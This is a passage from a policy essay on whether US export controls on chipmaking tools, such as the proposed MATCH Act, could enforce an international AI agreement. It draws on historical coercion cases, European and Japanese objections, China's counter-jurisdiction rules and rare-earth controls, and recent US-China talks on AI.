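FATF's current procedure is more predictable. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country with 20 or more poor ratings on the technical standards comes under review, then has a year to improve before it risks a public listing. FATF now lists members too, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts only three places in the Global North on one recent list. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* notes that FATF's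 members are mainly richer countries, while most poorer ones can influence the standards only through the regional bodies.

### European companies in Iran

Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for doing business with a target even when no American takes part, usually by threatening to cut them off from American markets and banks. Like the foreign direct product rule, they let the US government direct companies in other countries without asking those countries' governments.

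In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the US, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the US from the agreement anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including those on foreign companies.

European governments wanted to save the Iran nuclear deal. The EU extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and lets them sue for the damage those sanctions cause. The companies left Iran anyway. Total, a French oil company, gave up a large gas project and explained that American banks were involved in more than 90 percent of its financing. Losing those banks would have hurt Total more than any penalty under the blocking statute. Britain, France and Germany then created INSTEX,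 a company meant to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

Defenders of US leverage can fairly cite this as proof that companies will obey Washington over their own governments' objections. But the pressure produced no better agreement and wrecked the existing one. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the 3.67 percent the deal allowed. Its oil exports collapsed, then recovered, largely through sales to China.

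An earlier round of pressure had gone better, leading to the 2015 deal. The UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2010, and the EU imposed its own oil embargo in 2012, so European companies that left Iran were obeying their own governments. Besides having European consent, Washington had dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iranians had elected a more conciliatory president in 2013. Iran could also expect to gain by complying in 2015, whereas in 2018 it lost its sanctions relief despite having complied.

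### The five cases compared

| Case | Pressure, and on whom | Who joined | Compliance | Resentment or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bribery | US prosecutions of foreign companies, mostly after their governments had signed | 46 states, without China or India | Weak in many states | Complaints of American dominance, then joint settlements |
| Ozone layer | Members' ban on trade with non-members | Every UN member | Strong, with some smuggling and illegal production | Disputes over who pays |
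| Patents and copyright | US trade retaliation, above all against India and Brazil | All WTO members | New laws in most states, uneven enforcement | Lasting resentment, Doha Declaration in 2001 |
| Money laundering | Public listing, at first of non-members only | Nearly every government | New laws in most states, weak practice | IMF objections, then fixed criteria and listing of members |
| Iran | Threat to shut European companies out of American markets and banks | No new agreement to join | Companies obeyed, but Iran broke the nuclear limits | Blocking statute and INSTEX, neither effective |

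States that resented the pressure still joined the WTO and adopted FATF's standards, because staying out would have been worse for them. Resentment may have done more to weaken compliance. The patent and money laundering regimes, which put the most pressure on developing countries, both have many members that changed their laws and then enforced them poorly, though a lack of money and trained staff could also explain much of that.

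### Why these cases may mislead

Researchers tend to study regimes that exist, and including more cases where pressure failed might make coercion look much less effective. Pressure that fails early may leave little record beyond a few angry diplomatic notes, as the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline nearly did. In 2012 the European Union tried to charge all airlines using its airports for the carbon dioxide from their whole journey, including the part outside Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part, and Congress passed a law that let the American government bar US airlines too. By the end of the year, the EU had offered to suspend the charge for flights to and from other continents.

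The EU faced two great powers, while the targets in the five cases were mostly weaker. India in 1989 needed the American market far more than the US needed India's. China held out against the ozone treaty, but it was then a poor country that wanted help with the cost, and the treaty's members could afford to pay.

Iran is the only case in which the US pressed a rival over a strategic technology, and the 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. The other four regimes required much less. Companies that stopped making CFCs could sell substitutes, often to the same customers. TRIPS made copying drugs more expensive but didn't affect the military balance, and no country's security depends on bribing foreign officials. Limits on advanced AI would require China to give up something that might decide which country is stronger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also dealt with a technology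 of that kind, but it let the strongest powers keep their weapons.

For these reasons, the cases provide little evidence about whether China would accept a US-led agreement. They are a better guide to an agreement led jointly by the US and China, in which the two strongest powers would pressure smaller states that depend on their chips.

### What made pressure easier to accept

States accepted pressure more readily when it ended once they complied, and when someone other than the state applying it judged their compliance. The Montreal Protocol on ozone exempted non-members from its trade restrictions if the members confirmed that they were meeting its requirements. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had found that it was keeping to the nuclear deal. India changed its patent law but is still on the US watch list for intellectual property.

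It also helped when the powerful states had to follow the same rule. The US had to give up CFCs itself, and it had prosecuted its own companies for bribery long before it prosecuted most foreign ones. FATF's early blacklist, by contrast, listed only countries that were not FATF members.

Payment also mattered, most obviously to China and India in the ozone talks, as did the chance to change the terms later. Joint bribery settlements and the Doha Declaration both gave other governments more say over rules that the US had pushed hardest for, though neither removed the underlying inequality.

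Five cases cannot establish these points firmly. The ozone treaty had all four features and the 2018 sanctions on Iran had almost none, so comparing them cannot show which feature mattered. The evidence of resentment is also thin, since much of it comes from former negotiators and legal scholars, who may remember or emphasise the conflicts that suited their side. Changes within a single case are more informative. China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members had agreed to pay, which is decent evidence that compensation matters. The evidence that equal rules matter comes from much looser comparisons.

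The need for relief after compliance has the strongest support, partly because it rests on logic as well as history. A threat deters cheating only if a state that complies is treated better than one that cheats. If a government expects to lose its chips either way, it loses nothing more by cheating, so *L* in the earlier inequality is zero.

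## Whether allies cooperate when they are compelled

An AI agreement enforced through the chip supply would need companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to turn some customers away. It would also need officials in those countries to look for smuggled machines, question shippers and tell other governments what they found. American law can force the companies to do much of their part, but it cannot make foreign officials investigate thoroughly.

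Defenders of US leverage expect supplier governments to complain but comply, because their companies depend on American parts. Critics expect each round of pressure to use up goodwill that inspectors will need later. Both effects could be real. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to cheat, suppose compulsion raised the chance that denial follows detection from 75 to 95 percent, but lowered the chance of detection from 60 to 45 percent because allies volunteered less. The cheater's expected loss would fall slightly, from $22.5 billion to about $21.4 billion, so the pressure would not have strengthened deterrence. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

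### The Siberian pipeline

European governments have defeated American extraterritorial controls before. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that built equipment to American designs. Several of these European companies, including John Brown in Scotland and AEG-Kanis in West Germany, had already signed contracts to supply turbines.

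Their governments wanted them to deliver. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid John Brown and others to obey the American order, and France requisitioned compressors from the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American owner, to deliver seismic equipment it had withheld because of the ban. The judge found that the US had no jurisdiction over the sale under international law. The US government cut several of the companies off from American oil and gas equipment, but Reagan withdrew the ban that November, and the Soviet Union completed its pipeline.

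So European companies have defied Washington when their own governments ordered them to and they could bear the penalty. ASML could not bear it for long, because it needs a steady supply of American parts. In 1982, Western European governments wanted the gas, so they rejected the purpose of the ban as well as the method. European governments today mostly accept that some chipmaking machines should not go to China, but they object to Washington deciding which ones.

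### Persuasion and its gaps

Washington began its chip controls with both persuasion and pressure. BIS restricted American toolmakers in October 2022, before any ally had agreed to do the same, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. In November, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not copy the American measures one for one. By March 2023 she had announced Dutch controls. Japan's controls took effect that July, and the Dutch controls, which covered newer immersion lithography machines, took effect in September.

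Schreinemacher was right in that the allied controls were narrower than the American ones. The Dutch rules left out older immersion machines, and neither country copied the American rules that block even ordinary tools from going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also didn't match the American limits on servicing machines already in China. The delay also gave buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, although ASML attributed much of this to orders from earlier years.

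BIS then claimed authority over some of the older immersion machines in October 2023. Eleven months later, the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing, which gave Washington the restriction it wanted and returned the decision on each sale to The Hague. The exemption in BIS's December 2024 rules made this bargain a general one. In April 2025, the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its export control list.

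This record partly supports the defenders. Supplier governments tightened their controls while under American pressure and kept working with Washington afterwards. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* credits the American effort since 2022 with "some success". But the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security worries about China, so the order of events doesn't show how much of the tightening was due to American pressure. They also kept room to negotiate, which a bill now before Congress would largely remove.

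### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is the nearest existing model for replacing allied consent with US law. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in April.

Under the original text, American officials would have 60 days to list the chipmaking machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make well in large numbers, and the factories there that make advanced chips. All immersion lithography machines would go on the list, whatever their performance. Meanwhile American diplomats would ask each supplier government for two things:

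- it should refuse to let the listed machines go anywhere in those countries, apart from factories that foreign companies already run there;
- it should refuse to let its companies sell or service almost any tool at the listed factories.

After 150 days, officials would have to tell Congress whether every supplier government had done this and name any that had not. If Japan had and the Netherlands had not, the US would have to extend its jurisdiction to the listed machines leaving the Netherlands, either directly or by restricting the American components inside them. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to align.

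Under the text, officials "may" lift the American controls if a government aligns late, but they "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if that government later weakens its own controls. The whole law would expire after five years.

ASML would lose the sale whatever the Dutch government did. The government could only decide whether Dutch or American officials blocked it.

Within three weeks, Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor, offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

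| Provision | As introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales to listed factories, as asked of allies | Always refused | Normally refused |
| Licences for servicing at those factories | Always refused | Required, with no set answer |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

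In other respects the substitute is stricter. It would treat an ally that kept its law but granted licences too freely as having weakened its controls. It would also require American officials to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining the penalties they faced. One clause forbids any extension that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. American toolmakers see this as fair because they already face tighter rules than their competitors. In an AI agreement, a similar clause would give critics their best evidence that the rules served American business.

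The MATCH Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own defence bills, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 7 December, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Congress was still due to vote on the MATCH Act later that month. The deadline could change again before the vote.

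### Europe objects

In April the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment on the bill, saying it did not discuss other countries' draft laws (NTD, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*). By June ministers had gone to Washington twice about it, and NL Times described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly annoyed after the second trip (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

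The Dutch parliament and cabinet then decided to write to Congress. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill exceptionally unwise and, given existing rules, unnecessary, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma has cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington again. Darroch quotes him as saying, "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect."

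At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch complaint, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". These details come from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in publicising the dispute, but European outlets reported the same objections.

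France has hinted at retaliation without promising any. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. One of those instruments, a 2023 regulation against economic coercion, lets the EU respond with tariffs or restrictions on services and public contracts. President Macron, beside Jetten in Paris, said that Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure, but he did not name the United States.

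Japan is similarly exposed but has less bargaining power. The original bill names cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. Tokyo Electron makes these tools in competition with the American company Lam Research. Japan has no equivalent of the EU to bargain on its behalf, and it relies on American forces for its defence against China. It matched much of the American list in 2023, so it might do so again with less public argument than the Netherlands. If Japan complied quietly, that would not prove it was content, and European protests are poor evidence of Japan's view either way.

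### How much ASML would lose

European officials talk mostly about sovereignty, but a lot of money is also at stake. Chen, citing ASML's annual report, says Chinese customers brought in €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29.1 percent of sales. ASML's service business, which includes upgrades, earned €8.19 billion worldwide. *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (Pascoe, 2026) reports that the bank's analysts think the bill would leave revenue 10 percent below their forecast and earnings per share about 12 percent below. In their worst case, ASML would also lose up to half its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines.

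ASML already expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. Dutch protests have grown louder while the business at stake has shrunk, which is weak evidence that the appeals to sovereignty are more than cover for commercial interests. The evidence is weak because the bill was also much closer to passing in December than in April, and any government would have protested harder for that reason alone.

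The commercial cost of an AI agreement would depend on who led it. If the US led an agreement that excluded China, ASML would lose roughly what it stands to lose now. If the US and China led it jointly, most of the excluded states would be ones that buy no lithography machines, so ASML would lose very little. A limit on how many AI chips the world could make would cost ASML more, because it would also reduce demand for its machines from TSMC and Samsung.

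### The sponsors' reply

Supporters of the bill say Washington tried diplomacy and China kept buying. According to the bill's original text, adversaries "are exploiting gaps in the current export control regime". A House committee on China reported in October 2025 that China had spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in the previous year, equal to 39 percent of the main suppliers' global revenue. In April 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some deep ultraviolet machines to China as early as autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

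The bill's supporters consider servicing the most important gap. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, points out that deep ultraviolet machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them. It argues that ending this work could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, withholding service would partly undo the effect of sales that slower diplomacy had allowed. It would also help an AI agreement by giving suppliers leverage over machines that a state had stockpiled before the agreement began.

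The sponsors are right that gaps remain. Šefčovič's statement that "there is no leakage" does not address their complaint, because leakage usually means that goods slip past existing rules, and Moolenaar was complaining about sales that Dutch rules allow.

The evidence that diplomacy has failed is weaker. Several of the largest suppliers are American, so part of the $38 billion went through gaps in the American controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US has not substantially updated its own controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, and that the Trump administration has considered loosening some. Allies had little reason to tighten their rules while the US was hesitating over its own. If allies had refused after two years of patient negotiation, that would be much better evidence for compulsion.

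The timing of the pressure has also had little to do with the allies' actions. Support for the bill grew in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Sjoerdsma had said that month that talks with the Americans were going well. A Dutch official could reasonably doubt that cooperating does much to protect the Netherlands from such pressure.

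Cutting off service would also hurt some American buyers, including data-centre companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt halt to ASML's exports or servicing would reduce output at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC during a worldwide shortage and raise the price of devices and servers.

### A coalition that states choose to join

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI among friendly countries and reduce their reliance on China. Its signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and, since June 2026, the Netherlands. The political declaration they signed does not oblige them to match American export controls.

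States will join an American-led technology group without a legal threat. This is only modest evidence for the critics' view that partnership would work, because joining required very little of them. A government can sign a declaration about trusted suppliers and leave ASML's order book unchanged. An AI agreement would require much more, and the reasoning of Downs and colleagues about shallow treaties applies here too.

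The Dutch, too, were under some pressure when they joined Pax Silica. Darroch reports that the government hoped joining would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. The threat of the MATCH Act may therefore have helped bring the country in. If Congress passes the bill anyway, other governments will see that joining did not spare the Dutch. That would make it harder to persuade them to join later voluntary coalitions, including one to limit dangerous AI.

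### What governments say and what companies do

Governments exaggerate while a law is still being negotiated. Sjoerdsma has to sound unwilling to compromise before a vote in Congress, as Schreinemacher did in 2022, and neither statement is a good guide to what a Dutch government does once it has lost the argument. The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2019, usually after objecting to demands that it do so.

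Companies provide clearer evidence because they risk their own money. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. He objected to the law but did not threaten to ignore it. If Washington forbade servicing in Shanghai, ASML would very probably stop, just as Total left Iran in 2018 despite the EU's blocking statute. European retaliation could make American policy more expensive, but a tariff on American goods would not give ASML the parts it needs to disobey.

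Defenders therefore have the better case about sales. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether officials cooperate, and the evidence on that is thin. One piece of evidence is from 25 November, when the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart then issued a joint declaration that stressed the importance of their consultations on export controls. This shows an ally discussing its controls with China, their target, while resisting US efforts to tighten them, though it does not mean the Netherlands will share less with Washington. The Dutch also have to consider Chinese retaliation, which gives them another reason to keep talking to Beijing.

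If the bill passes in December with the 240-day deadline, the first evidence will come around August 2027. The least informative evidence will be whether the Netherlands and Japan have adopted matching controls by then, because their companies would otherwise face American ones. Analysts could learn more from cooperation that no American deadline can force. They could compare, before and after the law, how many export investigations the two governments opened, how many licensing and customs staff they hired, and how often they warned Washington about a suspicious buyer without being asked. A fall in unprompted warnings would support the critics even if sales to the listed factories stopped. But much of this information is secret, and cooperation could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a tariff dispute.

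The bill's five-year expiry would provide a clearer test of whether allies cooperate only under compulsion. If allied governments kept their controls after the American threat had lapsed, that would suggest they had come to agree with them, as Hurd thinks coerced parties sometimes do. If they dropped the controls within months, the law would have secured their compliance only while it was in force. If Congress rejects the bill, the sponsors' claim can be tested by whether the Dutch government restricts the servicing of machines in China without the threat that the United States will do so instead.

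## Whether China would join an agreement enforced through US controls

The Netherlands and Japan may resent American export law, but China, unlike them, is competing with the United States to build the most capable AI. An agreement without China would leave the American developers' main rival free to continue development.

Negotiators could approach Beijing in three ways. They could invite it to join a US-led agreement that was already denying it chips, use that denial to press it to negotiate other terms, or offer it joint leadership, although American law would still govern most of the chokepoints. China could reject the invitation and still negotiate, and it could negotiate for years without agreeing to joint leadership.

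### Beijing's objection

Chinese officials call US export law "long-arm jurisdiction". American lawyers use the phrase for a court's power over defendants from outside its state, but Chinese officials apply it to almost any US law that governs what foreigners do abroad.

The day after BIS issued its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, two Chinese ministries objected. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Guo said the US had stretched the idea of national security to interfere in China's trade with other countries and to go after China's high-tech industry. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted but also asked it to resume settling differences through consultation, according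 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Guo accuses the US of policing other countries' trade and of trying to hold Chinese industry back. An AI agreement could resolve the first complaint without resolving the second, since China would be just as short of chips if every supplier state freely adopted the controls.

Statements like these are weak evidence of what China would do, because its ministries object to most American controls in similar words and lose nothing by doing so. A law is stronger evidence, because companies and courts have to act on it.

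### A company under two laws

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published regulations against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026). Government lawyers must identify such measures, considering whether a measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection to the country claiming authority over it, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. They could quote Voetelink on how weak the connection is between the United States and a chip made abroad. Once they find a measure improper, no person or organisation may carry it out or help to do so.

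Suppose that China has stayed out of a US-led agreement, and that BIS forbids Tokyo Electron to service its machines at SMIC's factories. If Chinese officials have found the American rule improper, Tokyo Electron breaks Chinese law by obeying it. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, a law firm's guide, sets out what could follow:

- SMIC could sue in a Chinese court for its losses.
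- The justice authorities could order Tokyo Electron not to comply with the American rule.
- The government could put the company on a "malicious entity list", then freeze its property in China, stop its trade with China, fine it or refuse visas to its staff.
- The same penalties could extend to other companies that Tokyo Electron controls or helps to run.

If Tokyo Electron kept servicing the machines instead, it would face American fines and might lose access to American parts. Chinese citizens and organisations can ask Beijing for permission to comply with a foreign measure, which might help a subsidiary registered in China, but the text doesn't provide this option for a foreign parent company.

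A companion decree on supply chains, also from April, could cause problems sooner. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), it lets officials investigate foreign companies whose conduct merely threatens damage to Chinese supply chains, and it restricts how foreign organisations gather information about those supply chains inside China. Any system for tracking AI chips needs that kind of information. A supplier that tried to satisfy BIS by asking a Chinese data centre where it got its processors might be breaking the decree.

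China has started to use these powers. It added 67 names to an older blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, in 2025, up from three in 2024. In May 2026 the commerce ministry used rules from 2021 to order Chinese companies not to comply with US sanctions on five oil refiners accused of buying from Iran. According to the law firm Linklaters, the first formal finding under the new regulations came later that month and concerned a European Union investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. A finding in August was also aimed at an EU investigation, this time of the retailer JD.com, as Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports. So China first tried the new regulations on the EU, which has fewer ways to retaliate than the US does.

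Most toolmakers would probably still obey Washington, for the same reason Total left Iran. But China can hurt them more than the EU could hurt Total, because it can freeze their assets and withhold materials they need. Some would invent a commercial reason for leaving a Chinese customer. Others would ask their governments for help, which would give those governments another reason to resist American controls.

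The regulations would not stop China from joining an agreement. Where China and another state both claim authority over the same conduct, Article 4 lets them settle the matter by treaty. The commerce ministry also said its May order did not affect China's international obligations. If China ratified an agreement that provided for chip denial, its lawyers would struggle to argue that a denial under it breached international law. They could still object if BIS added conditions of its own.

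Article 4 also undercuts the principle behind China's complaint, because Beijing uses it to claim authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection to China. The regulations don't define "appropriate".

### Rare earths

China had already shown that it could use a chokepoint of its own, the supply of rare earths. Manufacturers use several of these 17 metals in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory equipment, and ASML's machines rely on such magnets to position wafers. China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply, according to *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay published by China Focus.

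In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, a magnet shortage had stopped production at several car and parts factories in the US and Europe, including a Ford plant in Chicago. In late May, Washington told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, and Washington lifted the software ban in July.

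China went further on 9 October, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Its commerce ministry announced controls on certain goods made outside China, on two grounds that resemble the American rules. The first applied to foreign-made magnets and related products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For a part worth $1,000, $1 of Chinese rare earths would have been enough, whereas the ordinary US threshold for a part going to China is more than $250 of controlled American content. The second applied to rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. Officials would have decided case by case whether to approve exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

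China had been moving towards extraterritorial rules for some time. At the end of the Biden administration, the research firm Rhodium Group noted in *Slaying Self-Reliance* that China's limits on critical materials already copied American extraterritorial provisions, and that Beijing was retaliating partly to discourage US partners from matching American controls.

The October rules on foreign-made goods were to start on 1 December 2025. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the rules for a year, while the US suspended its extension of the Entity List. The April licensing rules stayed in force. In June 2026, China barred people and organisations in every country from passing Chinese-made dual-use (civil and military) goods to ten American entities, according to National Business Daily's *Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 23 of 2026* (2026).

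Each government had found that the other could stop its factories, and both backed down. A US-led agreement would give China a reason to restrict magnet exports again, and the first companies to run short might be Dutch, Japanese or South Korean. Under a jointly led agreement, the same leverage could help by making China less exposed to American bad faith, since it could answer a wrongful chip cutoff with a cutoff of its own. China's leverage would still be weaker than that of the US, because other countries can open mines and refineries over several years, and losing magnets would hurt American carmakers long before it slowed an AI company.

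The 2025 exchange also shows the limits of pressure. Pressure brought Chinese officials to London, but the two sides bargained one set of export controls against another, and neither accepted a limit on its own technology.

### Nuclear treaties

In 1968 China's state press denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud designed by the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their nuclear monopoly. China joined the treaty in March 1992. Defenders of leverage can point out that a government may condemn a regime as great-power domination for two decades and then join it.

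By 1992, however, joining the treaty required China to give up very little, and no supplier was withholding anything from China until it joined. China was one of the five states that could keep their nuclear weapons, because it had tested a bomb before the cut-off date of 1 January 1967. It had held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council since 1971, so it could veto any sanctions for breaking the treaty. It also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and France, the only other one of the five still outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join.

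The closest AI equivalent would be a treaty that let China keep its most capable models and gave it a veto over enforcement, while smaller countries promised not to build their own. China's accession is therefore some reason to think it would join a jointly led agreement, but it is very little help in predicting whether China would join a US-led one that subjected it to the controls.

A later episode is better evidence that withholding technology can work. American companies could not sell nuclear reactors to China because Washington had not put a 1985 cooperation agreement into effect. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, tightened its nuclear export rules and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters that coordinates such rules. President Clinton then allowed the agreement to take effect. China had given up only a sideline in return. The student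 essay, drawing on the political scientist William Norris, argues that economic pressure works only if the demand is proportionate, because a state will not give up an interest it regards as existential, however much economic pain it suffers. Asking for inspections of data centres on both sides might be proportionate, but asking China to stay behind the United States indefinitely would not be.

China has also accepted limits on its own weapons, even when it was behind. It stopped nuclear testing in 1996 after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000, and signed the treaty banning further tests. Neither country has ratified that treaty. China did ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so it already belongs to an agreement that denies goods to non-members. Members may not trade certain chemicals with states outside the convention, and inspectors visit commercial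 chemical plants.

China has also voted for sanctions. From 2006 to 2017 it supported a series of Security Council resolutions that restricted trade with North Korea, its neighbour and ally, though it did not always enforce them strictly, and in 2022 it vetoed another. China could have blocked any of these measures, but it has no veto over BIS's chip rules.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

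Both governments have signalled concern that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, according to China Focus. In the first six months of 2025, China published as many national standards on AI safety as in the previous three years, and its leading AI companies have signed a voluntary safety pledge.

China's concern about losing control of AI matters because a government that saw no danger would have little reason to accept limits. But Beijing may still prefer to manage the risk through its own regulators, or through the international body for AI cooperation that it is promoting. China can also change its own standards at any time, so its talks with Washington are better evidence of what it will accept from others.

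Those talks began with narrow subjects. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that a human, not AI, should control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that each side published, which are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

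*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Either side would alert the other directly about a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements leave out who would staff the alert channel and what would happen after an alert.

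BIS issued its new chip rule on 16 November. Despite the threats from the two Chinese ministries, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

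The sequence shows that new American pressure does not necessarily end talks, at least while the two governments ask so little of each other. The US has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, but that pressure may not have produced the talks, because both governments have other reasons to hold them, including trade and their own fear of accidents. Nothing they have announced would limit how capable a system either country may build, or let one inspect the other's data centres.

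In public, Trump is now more reluctant than Xi to accept global AI rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump had already said after the September summit that he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's position is easy to hold while Trump refuses global rules, because Xi does not have to say whether he would accept a limit on Chinese developers.

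### Why China might refuse, and how to tell

China would very probably refuse to join a US-led agreement. It would have to accept rules made by governments that describe holding back its chip industry as one of their aims, and it does not seem to value the access to chips it would get in return as highly as the plan requires. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, had attracted "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply. He has an interest in saying that American controls are firm and that Chinese chips are years behind, and Chinese companies might order far more of Nvidia's best models. Even so, a government that passes up chips it is already allowed to buy is unlikely to accept a rival's inspectors in order to buy more.

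It is harder to predict whether China would share leadership, because it could refuse for any of three reasons. It might object to any use of coercion, to being coerced itself, or to any serious limit on AI. The table shows how a government with only one of these objections would respond to different offers.

| Offer to China | Objects to coercion | Objects to being the target | Objects to limits on AI |
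|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits and inspections, without chip denial | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Equal limits, with chip denial that China can veto | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Joint chip denial against other states, without limits on Chinese developers | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

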